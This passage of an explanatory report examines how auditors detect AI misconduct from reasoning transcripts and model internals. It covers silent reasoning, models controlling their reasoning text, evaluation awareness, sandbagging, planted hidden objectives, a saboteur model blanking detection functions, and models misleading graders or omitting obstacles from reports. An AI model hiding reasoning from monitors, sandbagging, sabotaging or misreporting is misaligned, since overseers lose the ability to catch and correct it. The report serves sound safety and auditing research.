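Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from those on which it merely tends to. The invoice agent didn't need to write out its reasoning to take its shortcut, because deciding to add a special rule takes one short thought. Many of the cheats that auditors look for are equally simple, and auditors have been able to find them in the reasoning largely because models tended to write them down. A long plan to sabotage a project without anyone noticing would probably require written steps. Even then, the written steps might all look harmless while the incriminating part stayed in the model's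 activations.

### Problems solved with no working shown

AISI measures how much a model can do without written steps by giving it maths problems and requiring an answer with no working. The researchers rate each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes. None of the models AISI had previously tested got beyond about 6 minutes.

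Both figures are estimates, and the higher one is particularly doubtful. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card (the safety report that OpenAI published with the model), puts the figure at about 30 minutes. AISI warns in the system card that contamination may have inflated the result. If the problems or close copies were in the training data, the model may have remembered some answers instead of working them out. Newly written problems would be a good check, but outsiders can't repeat the test on this model because OpenAI doesn't offer the public the setting that turns reasoning off.

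GPT-6 Astra also couldn't necessarily do every job that takes a person 40 minutes without leaving a trace. An agent that repairs software has to open files and run commands, and the log records these whether or not the agent explains them. But the agent could silently do the thinking between two tool calls, including choosing between an honest repair and a shortcut.

### Control over the reasoning text

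AISI also instructed models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep doing so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. According to OpenAI's system card, when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in controlling it 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%.

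A rough calculation suggests why length matters so much. If a model followed its instructions in 60.9% of 1,000-token passages, and its success in each passage was independent of the others, it would follow them through ten passages in a row only 0.7% of the time. However, GPT-6 Astra also writes less reasoning than earlier models, which gives it fewer chances to break its instructions.

These tests measure what models can do when told to. AISI's report has no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use, so the 60.9% is not an estimate of the share of transcripts with something missing.

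A model can also omit the real reason for an answer without being told to and without trying to hide it. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. One test that Korbak and colleagues mention is to alter the text and check whether the final output changes. In the invoice run, a researcher could replace the sentence about a special rule with a plan to trace the rounding error, then let the agent continue. If the agent added the special rule anyway, it probably had not been relying on that sentence. An auditor who has only finished transcripts can't do this test, because it requires running the model again.

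Korbak and colleagues accept that reasoning text is always an incomplete record. They still consider it worth monitoring because when models have exploited a flaw in their training or manipulated data, their reasoning text has often included plain statements of it, such as "Let's hack".

### Models that suspect a test

In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote markedly less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

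The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in those runs. A model may represent the possibility that it is in a test and still act as it otherwise would. To measure an effect, researchers have to compare the model's behaviour with and without some cue, such as a notice about a monitor. OpenAI's finding is more troubling for auditors because the notice changed the text they would want to read.

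Auditors also can't easily track this awareness over time by counting how often models write about it. A future model that mentioned a possible test in 20% of runs might suspect tests less often than Mythos 5.2, or just as often without writing it down. Mowshowitz believes GPT-6 Astra was already aware of many evaluations without mentioning it. The problem is worst for outsiders who run their own tests, which are otherwise their most independent source of transcripts.

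### What makes models harder to monitor

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigates why models are getting better at reasoning without written steps and at controlling their reasoning text.

Better pretraining is one cause of reasoning without written steps. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8. A better model might give it a probability of one in six, for a perplexity of 6. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing anything down.

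draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of this link and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. This could be useful to auditors. If the relationship is stable, they could use a new model's perplexity to estimate how much it can do silently, even if the developer withholds the setting they would need to test it. But models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, so a correlation across models can't show how much of the change is due to perplexity itself.

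OpenAI found that some changes in architecture have the same effect. One candidate is recurrent depth, in which a model passes information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. This lets the model take more steps that each depend on the last, without writing them out. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-6 Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes this has done little to make the model harder to monitor. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors, but that this was not intentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

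OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to greater capability. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for greater capability alone to explain. Outsiders can't settle the question from transcripts, because a gap in the reasoning looks the same whatever caused it.

A model's control over its reasoning text can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that an OpenAI paper from March found the opposite for reinforcement learning, so the effect may depend on training details.

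Researchers worry about training that scores the reasoning itself. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model trained to produce reasoning that looks acceptable may stop showing how it reaches its decisions. OpenAI has scored some models' reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. An auditor could not have discovered the mistake from those models' transcripts, and the reviewer also relied on evidence that OpenAI had gathered.

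OpenAI warns that both abilities are "imperfect proxies for monitorability". A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can avoid a topic when asked may never do so unprompted. OpenAI still concludes that models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

A more direct approach is to give a monitor transcripts that researchers already know to contain misbehaviour, mixed with others that don't, and count its mistakes. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets that OpenAI uses to evaluate monitorability, together with code for a score called g-mean²:

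g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because its specificity is 0. Outsiders can use these datasets too, but if they receive only a summary of a model's reasoning, a low score may be due to the summary.

### What customers can read

Model developers often see much more of the reasoning than their customers do. Claude's customers, for example, get a summary at most. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can keep every token, but the log they give an auditor may still leave out the reasoning.

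Suppose that in a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, an agent knowingly hard-codes an answer in 50 and writes down that it is doing so in 30 of those. The developer has the raw logs, but the customer has summaries that preserve only 15 of the 30 admissions. A scanner that detects 80% of the admissions in its input would find 24 in the raw logs and 12 in the summaries. The customer would therefore learn of 12 of the 50 cases (24%), and a perfect scanner would raise that only to 15 (30%).

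Human readers checking the scanner's results wouldn't notice the problem if they read the same summaries. They would find 15 admissions, see that the scanner had caught 12, and report a sensitivity of 80%. An auditor could estimate how much the summaries leave out by asking the developer for the raw reasoning from a random sample of runs and comparing it with the summaries.

Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether developers should remedy this by publishing the raw reasoning, because doing so could backfire. If embarrassing passages became public, developers would feel pressure to train models to write reasoning that looks safe, and that training could make the reasoning less informative. Showing the raw text only to auditors, in confidence, would reduce this risk.

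### Keeping the reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues want developers to test monitorability regularly, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier version. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, developers do this reporting through a filing to the AI Office.

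Training might also reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H(output) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(output | reasoning) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If eight answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits. If the reasoning narrows them to two equally likely answers, 1 bit remains, so the mutual information is 2 bits.

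The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, each in a different way, and monitorability improved in all three. The method needs neither labels nor a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor. But reasoning can predict an output without explaining the motive. For example, a reader who saw "I will return 107.10 for this order number" could predict the exact edit but couldn't tell whether the agent knew that the customer would object.

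### What actions still reveal

Long tasks offer some protection even without new training. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. OpenAI's tests support this view. When GPT-6 Astra needed written reasoning to complete a task, it did not seem able to disguise that reasoning as something else.

Actions also leave traces, whatever the reasoning contains. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) writes that the agents in recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in their reasoning, logs and other records. Rein adds that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do. This is encouraging, although we are less likely to know about incidents that left little evidence. Rein also argues that people should treat transcripts as untrusted input and protect the systems that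 record them as carefully as any other critical security system.

Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An auditor can catch such omissions by comparing the closing message with the tool results, without knowing what the model was thinking.

The experts AISI interviewed in May disagreed about whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm. In AISI's simulated sandboxes, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that read only their actions.

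Some misconduct also involves no suspicious action. A model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, gives wrong answers that look much like honest mistakes. An auditor might notice that it failed easy problems but solved harder ones of the same kind. OpenAI concedes in its system card that it probably could not reliably catch GPT-6 Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The company is therefore investigating alternatives to reading the reasoning, including monitors that read a model's activations.

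## Contests between text-only auditors and auditors who see inside

Auditors might make up for missing reasoning by looking inside the model. To find out how much this helps, researchers run auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden property and ask auditors to find it. Because the researchers know what the property is, they can score the auditors, which is rarely possible with a commercial model.

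Text-only auditors in these games can usually question the model, and in some games they can also write the opening words of its reply or have it continue a plain document. An outsider who receives only finished transcripts can do none of this.

### A hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They had trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model got this objective. It read documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to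 act on 47 of them without admitting why. The auditors had to find the common cause of these habits.

Three of the four teams in the auditing game found the model's hidden objective. Those three could inspect the weights and search the training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. Because that team lacked both the weights and the training data, we can't tell from the game which one it needed. The sample is also tiny. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the text-only team.

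The model's text did contain clues. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about reward-model biases. When the model continued a third-person description of an assistant, 11.4% did. At the higher rate, twenty samples would have a 91% chance of including at least one clue, although an auditor would still have to recognise it. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave Llama 3.3 70B the same objective, and both techniques almost never worked on it. So a text-only technique's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

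Later in 2025, Anthropic had language-model agents play the game, so it could be repeated many times. A single agent won 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

### Deliberate underperformance

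In the UK AI Security Institute's game on sandbagging, one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Some of the harmless models had odd habits, so that auditors who flagged anything strange would raise false alarms.

The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also fine-tune the models, meaning train them further. These are their stated probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

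| Model | Truth | Before fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly before fine-tuning and two afterwards. Tossing a coin would get two and a half right on average. They flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers before fine-tuning and two of the three afterwards. The probabilities they gave may overstate their confidence, because to win they had to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every harmless model at most 50%.

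The false alarms show that expectations can mislead a reader. Yew was a copy of a small model that the auditors already knew to be harmless, with added layers that did nothing. The auditors expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so its ordinary failures looked suspicious. A language-model agent that read Baobab's transcripts treated Baobab's score of 49.9% as a possible sign that the model was aiming for an inconspicuous result.

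The best evidence in the first phase came from inside the models. The auditors used linear probes, which multiply each number in an activation x by a weight and add up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The probes were trained to separate activations recorded while a model played an honest character from those recorded while it played a dishonest one. Cedar's scores were high on many tests, but the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

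There were good reasons to doubt the probes. Harmless turns of phrase set them off on Baobab and Oak. Maple looked deceptive when compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when the researchers used a larger, more varied set after the game. Oak's probe failed a basic check because its scores didn't rise when the auditors told Oak to underperform. The probes were trained on simple true and false statements, so nobody could be sure what they measured on a programming test.

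Fine-tuning gave the clearest result. Cedar improved sharply after training on one correct answer to a test question. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak, which would have improved by about 35 percentage points on the hacking exercises. But Baobab also gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, which they can do without knowing which models are sandbagging.

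The game had no text-only team, so it compared methods rather than auditors. Taylor and colleagues assessed ten methods, some only after the game, and rated transcript reading among the least useful. Transcript reading had worked better in an earlier practice game with simpler models. The auditors in that game used only transcripts and prompts. They caught one of two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other, and raised no false alarms about three harmless models.

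### When text was enough

Text-only auditing did much better against models that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless ones. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

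The auditor classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each harmless model a probability below 50%. Random guessing would classify all five correctly one time in 32. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a program that monitored models for misconduct, and it made the program's detection functions return nothing. The edit was enough to reveal the problem, as it was with the invoice agent.

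The automated agent's summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of notes. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misconduct and the others average 2, the overall average is 2.08, which is too close to 2 to raise suspicion. The human auditor succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

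This is good evidence that an auditor can detect open sabotage from transcripts, but not that it can detect sabotage a model conceals. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared text-only tools with tools that see inside the model, testing both on models that kept secrets. One model hid a secret word, one hid the encoded instructions it followed, and one hid the user's gender. The auditor was a small language model that was told what kind of secret to look for.

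When the auditor asked about the secret directly, two text-only techniques worked more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. The auditor either started the model's reply for it or had it write the user's next message. Internal tools helped less, partly because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret. Nothing worked well for the secret word. On ordinary questions, where the models were using their secrets, readings of their activations helped the auditor. Readings from the original models, before they were trained on the secrets, gave almost no help, so the signal came from the secrets.

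Cywiński and colleagues count both text-only techniques as black-box, but note that having a model continue a half-written user message is not a standard option. A text-only auditor in an auditing game may therefore have access to techniques that a paying customer does not.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or hard-coding answers to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour with either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and gave the model either weaker or stronger training not to admit it.

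An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write user messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
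| These three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Shifting activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The five internal tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations, and with the stronger training they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind raised success by more than 2.1 points.

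Text-only tools therefore won, but they relied on the helper, a language model that wrote up to 100 prompts at a time and could follow hints from the agent. Without the helper, the same text-only techniques produced no gain, so their win can't be explained simply by text being better evidence. Three of the internal tools, including the sparse autoencoder, gave the agent readings from 50 prompts that it couldn't change. A more flexible version of these tools might do better.

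Internal tools did help the agent solve some cases. In one set of runs, the agent had to discover that a model was biased against AI regulation. It succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations. But two of the text-only tools with a helper each succeeded in 15. A text-only tool also exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no internal tool helped expose that behavior.

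The agent sometimes had the right clue but missed its meaning. When it audited a model that hard-coded answers, the autoencoder returned features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for hard-coding. A codebook that listed the behaviour in advance might have helped more than another tool.

These success rates also don't count false accusations. The agent could succeed with nine wrong guesses and one right one, and it knew that every model had something to find. The shift towards "honesty" led models to confess to faults they did not have. Auditors considering one of these tools should first try it on models with nothing to find and count the false accusations.

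### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a way to describe activations in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under audit:

1. The verbaliser receives h, the list of numbers that the audited model computed at one layer for one token. It writes a few short passages, z, describing h.
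2. The reconstructor receives only z and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both models to make the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², as small as possible.

This resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a passage of text takes the place of the list of features. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error ÷ average error when always guessing the mean activation)

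If guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA gives 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not require readable text. Without preparatory training, some early versions produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of what a model might be thinking about at each point. This kept the explanations in English, but it also meant that another model's guesses shaped their content.

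The researchers then had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the model from Marks and colleagues' game. Agents with an NLA could find the hidden objective without any training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with other tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's explanations for that answer, and found a mention of known reward-model biases.

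Two choices may have made this easier. First, the NLA read a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not their common cause, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to pick. Second, the researchers changed the grader, Claude Opus 4.6, to give more credit to evidence from a model's internals, and adjusted its instructions until it agreed with them on 22 reports. This change may have corrected an unfair rule, but it favours NLAs. It would help if outsiders graded a sample of the reports.

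### Weights, training data and fine-tuning

Repeated audits of this one model help separate kinds of access that the first game combined. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder trained on the model's documents may largely be a complicated way to search the training data. Their own autoencoder, trained on general text, gave no reliable benefit.

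Training data can be enough without any view of the activations. When agents could search only the model's pretraining documents, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse because they wrongly expected the cause to be in that data and searched there. The NLA did help when all the data was available.

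So either the weights or the training data can be enough to find this objective, and more of one can partly replace the other. A text-only auditor who could search the training data might well beat an auditor who had only the weights, if the training documents described the model's objective in plain words. If the objective arose from millions of rewarded attempts instead, there might be no such document to find.

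The sandbagging game is the best evidence on fine-tuning, but the auditors in its second phase also had more time and already knew the models. A cleaner experiment would assign different auditors to each combination of access to weights, training data and fine-tuning, and give them all the same number of hours. A developer could offer fine-tuning without revealing the model's internals by training it on an auditor's examples and returning only the new answers.

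### When the explanation is generated text

An NLA gives auditors a second text to interpret, and that text can be wrong. For a passage about Korean royal history, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that appeared at several nearby tokens were more often true. The researchers could check these claims against the passage, but they can't do that for claims about a model's thoughts, and the same patterns may not hold there.

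Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the description is correct.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this with an experiment. An explanation could be matched to the right activation out of 40 in 95.0% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance. Replacing one claim in the explanation with a false one lowered the match rate only to 94.9%. The false claim increased the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for the explanation of a different activation.

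This matters because auditors often care about a single claim. For the invoice agent, one explanation might read "adding a special rule for one order, knowing that it hides the error", while another might end with "believing that the customer wants it" instead. Both could give nearly the same reconstruction, but only the first describes deception. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges faithfulness claim by claim, by whether each is true of the activation and grounded in it.

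An explanation of a model's activations may also express the knowledge of the model that wrote it, rather than that of the audited model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested older methods on simple facts, such as a country's currency. On Llama, the better method answered 64% of questions correctly from the activations, but the same model also got 64% when it read the original text instead. On Ministral, another open model, the scores were 61% from the activations and 68% from the text. When the model writing the explanations knew something that the audited model did not, it often filled in the answer from its own knowledge.

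In the hidden-objective game, the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it had its own knowledge of the Oxford study. If its output mentions the study, an auditor can infer that the audited model probably has that knowledge too. This is enough to win the game, but the mention is much weaker evidence that the audited model was thinking about the study when it added chocolate to a recipe.

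Changing an activation and checking whether the model's output changes is a better test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the explanation indicated that it planned to end with "rabbit". Researchers edited the explanation to describe a mouse, then used the reconstructor to turn that edit into a change in the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended on "mouse" or "house" instead, so at least some explanations capture something that the model uses. A similar experiment about rewards could not be repeated through Anthropic's public interface, because the model's behaviour depended on small details of the researchers' setup.

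### False alarms and repeatability inside the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an NLA to look for cases where the model suspected a test but didn't say so. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the NLA's explanation of any of them mentioned a test. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced such a suspicion.

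The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing tests. This 4% false-alarm rate is encouraging, but with so few transcripts the true rate could be as high as 14%, so a result just above 5% means little. The grader's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations, which suggests the labels are fairly reliable but doesn't show whether the explanations were true. Checking 50 explanations per transcript also makes an accidental flag more likely, just as longer answers do for sparse features.

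The researchers found better evidence by changing the situation. More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate, and shifting the model's activations towards or away from awareness of a test moved the rate in the expected direction. The method can therefore help compare conditions, but it can't measure how strongly a model suspects a test. In a test about blackmail, reading the model's words revealed more suspicion than the NLA did, probably because the 50 random tokens mostly missed the passage where the model voiced it.

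Labels written by models can mislead auditors here too. After the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues looked at the sparse features of an unaltered Llama model on the same tests. The most active feature had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. In a suspect model, an auditor could easily mistake that label for evidence of sandbagging. In the replication of the hidden-objective model, one feature fired whenever the model exploited any of several biases, which looks like a real discovery. But in the original Llama, the same feature fired mainly on technical and scientific text. Its meaning had apparently changed with training, so a label based on the original model would not have helped.

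Some internal methods also depend heavily on chance. Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the sandbagging models to try to disrupt the underperformance. On average, the best score with noise was 1.09 times the score without it on tasks where the models sandbagged, and 1.04 times on tasks where they did well. The results varied by more than the gap between these averages, so auditors would need many runs with different random seeds to measure it. The features that sparse autoencoders learn also change with the seed.

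When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to answer questions about activations, simple rewording also changed the scores by about 10%. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that their NLAs improved on every test early in training, but that longer training could make some auditing results worse. Two auditors who stopped training at different points might therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. As with sparse autoencoders, an auditor could train a second NLA to see whether the finding recurs.

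### Planted and natural behaviour

All these games depend on behaviour that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than behaviour that arises naturally. Training on a narrow set of examples can leave obvious traces in a model's activations. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues found that internal tools worked unrealistically well on the model with the secret word. They then mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data, and the advantage largely disappeared.

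The way a behavior is planted in a model can help text-only auditors too. In AuditBench, having the model continue plain text succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behavior from documents, probably because the technique resembles how they were trained. This resemblance may explain much of the technique's lead.

In other ways, planted behaviour may be harder to find. The sandbagging models had learned to underperform directly, so they didn't need to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might have to work out when and how to do it, and its written reasoning could reveal this. It might also resist fine-tuning better than the planted sandbaggers did. The games don't show whether natural behaviour would favour text-only auditors or auditors who see inside.

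Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a behaviour that nobody had planted in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. The researchers guessed that the training data contained prompts that had been translated into English with their answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This strongly supports the explanations, because they led to a prediction about something outside the model. But an outsider without the training data could not have confirmed that prediction.

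In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to indicate that it had not. The NLA's explanations described an attempt to mislead a grader. A text-only auditor could have caught the false claim by comparing it with the program, so the NLA added only evidence of the motive. The researchers selected these cases to illustrate the method, so the cases don't show how often it succeeds.

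Agents' transcripts are also far longer than most conversations in these games. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. Explaining every token of a 13-million-token run, like the one Transect's developers analysed, would produce about 6.5 billion tokens of explanations. Bazzani and Mossing have made NLAs more effective on long transcripts, but auditors will probably still need to scan the text first to decide which activations to read.

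## What access auditors are offered, and what more would cost

In auditing games, researchers decide how much of a model the auditors can see. With commercial models, the developer usually decides, although laws and voluntary codes have begun to limit that choice. Deeper access can make an audit more reliable, but it takes more money and skilled staff, and it risks a leak that may be impossible to undo.

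### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues made the case for deeper access in early 2024. Their argument has five main premises, and newer models have affected some more than others:

1. Queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. This doesn't depend on any particular model, so it still holds. An agent that misbehaves only when it reads a certain code phrase could pass thousands of random tests.
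2. Auditors who can see inside a model have stronger tools. With gradients, for example, software can calculate which changes to an input would push a model towards failure. In 2024, several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such calculations on open models and reusing the resulting prompts. Those models are now obsolete, and the auditing games since then have given mixed results. Fine-tuning was the most useful tool against sandbagging, but text-only tools did best in AuditBench.
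3. Models don't explain themselves reliably. The evidence for this came from before today's reasoning models, whose raw reasoning has exposed a good deal of misconduct. The premise is therefore too strong for raw reasoning, although that reasoning is becoming less informative. It still applies to what agents say about their conduct afterwards.
4. Background information helps auditors choose tests and trace faults to their causes. Newer models haven't weakened this. In the hidden-objective game, a search of the training documents could be enough to find the answer.
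5. Safeguards can make leaks about as unlikely as they are under practices that companies already accept. This premise rests on comparisons with financial audits and nuclear inspections, not on experience with AI.

Casper and colleagues also argue that access to a model's internals could help show that a failure is absent. For example, if no classifier could recover a user's politics from the model's activations, the model could hardly be flattering users according to their politics. The logic is sound, but an auditor can try only some classifiers, and those may fail because they are too simple. The probes in the sandbagging game were unreliable even when there was sandbagging to detect.

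The paper also says that, as far as the public knew in January 2024, all outside audits of the leading models had been black-box. This is out of date, because METR has since read raw chains of thought from four developers' internal models. But Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators still had only black-box access, and access to internals remained very limited.

### The argument that queries are the minimum

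*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) examines the minimum access an auditor needs by comparing access to a model's training data, its training procedure, its architecture without the weights, and the finished model. The same data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so only the finished model gives evidence about the system people will use. Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query it.

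Cen and Alur see several practical advantages in black-box audits. Queries reveal few trade secrets, and auditors can use them to test situations that haven't happened yet. The same test works on models with different designs. Software is also easier to test than people. If an auditor asked a company's recruiters to assess invented applicants, the recruiters could hide their usual prejudices. Cen and Alur say a black-box audit, by contrast, is guaranteed to reflect how an AI system behaves in practice.

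Auditors can no longer assume that leading models behave the same way in tests as in real use, because these models often consider whether they are being tested and may act differently if they think so. This makes transcripts from real customers valuable, since they show what the agent did outside tests.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice. They expect some audits to need more than query access, but doubt that auditors often need access to the whole training pipeline. Both papers treat the ability to query a model as a starting point, and an auditor who receives only finished transcripts lacks that ability.

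To work out how much more evidence an audit needs, Cen and Alur suggest treating it as a hypothesis test. The auditor writes the requirement as a quantity g that must not exceed zero, then chooses what to presume until the evidence shows otherwise:

- presumption of compliance: g ≤ 0
- presumption of non-compliance: g > 0

Suppose the invoice agent is allowed to hard-code answers in at most 1% of its repairs, so g is its true rate minus 0.01. The developer releases 50 random transcripts, and the auditor can recognise hard-coding perfectly. If the auditor presumes that the agent complies, it takes at least three cases of hard-coding to reject that presumption at the usual 5% level. An agent that hard-codes in 4% of its repairs, four times the limit, would produce fewer than three cases and pass about two times in three.

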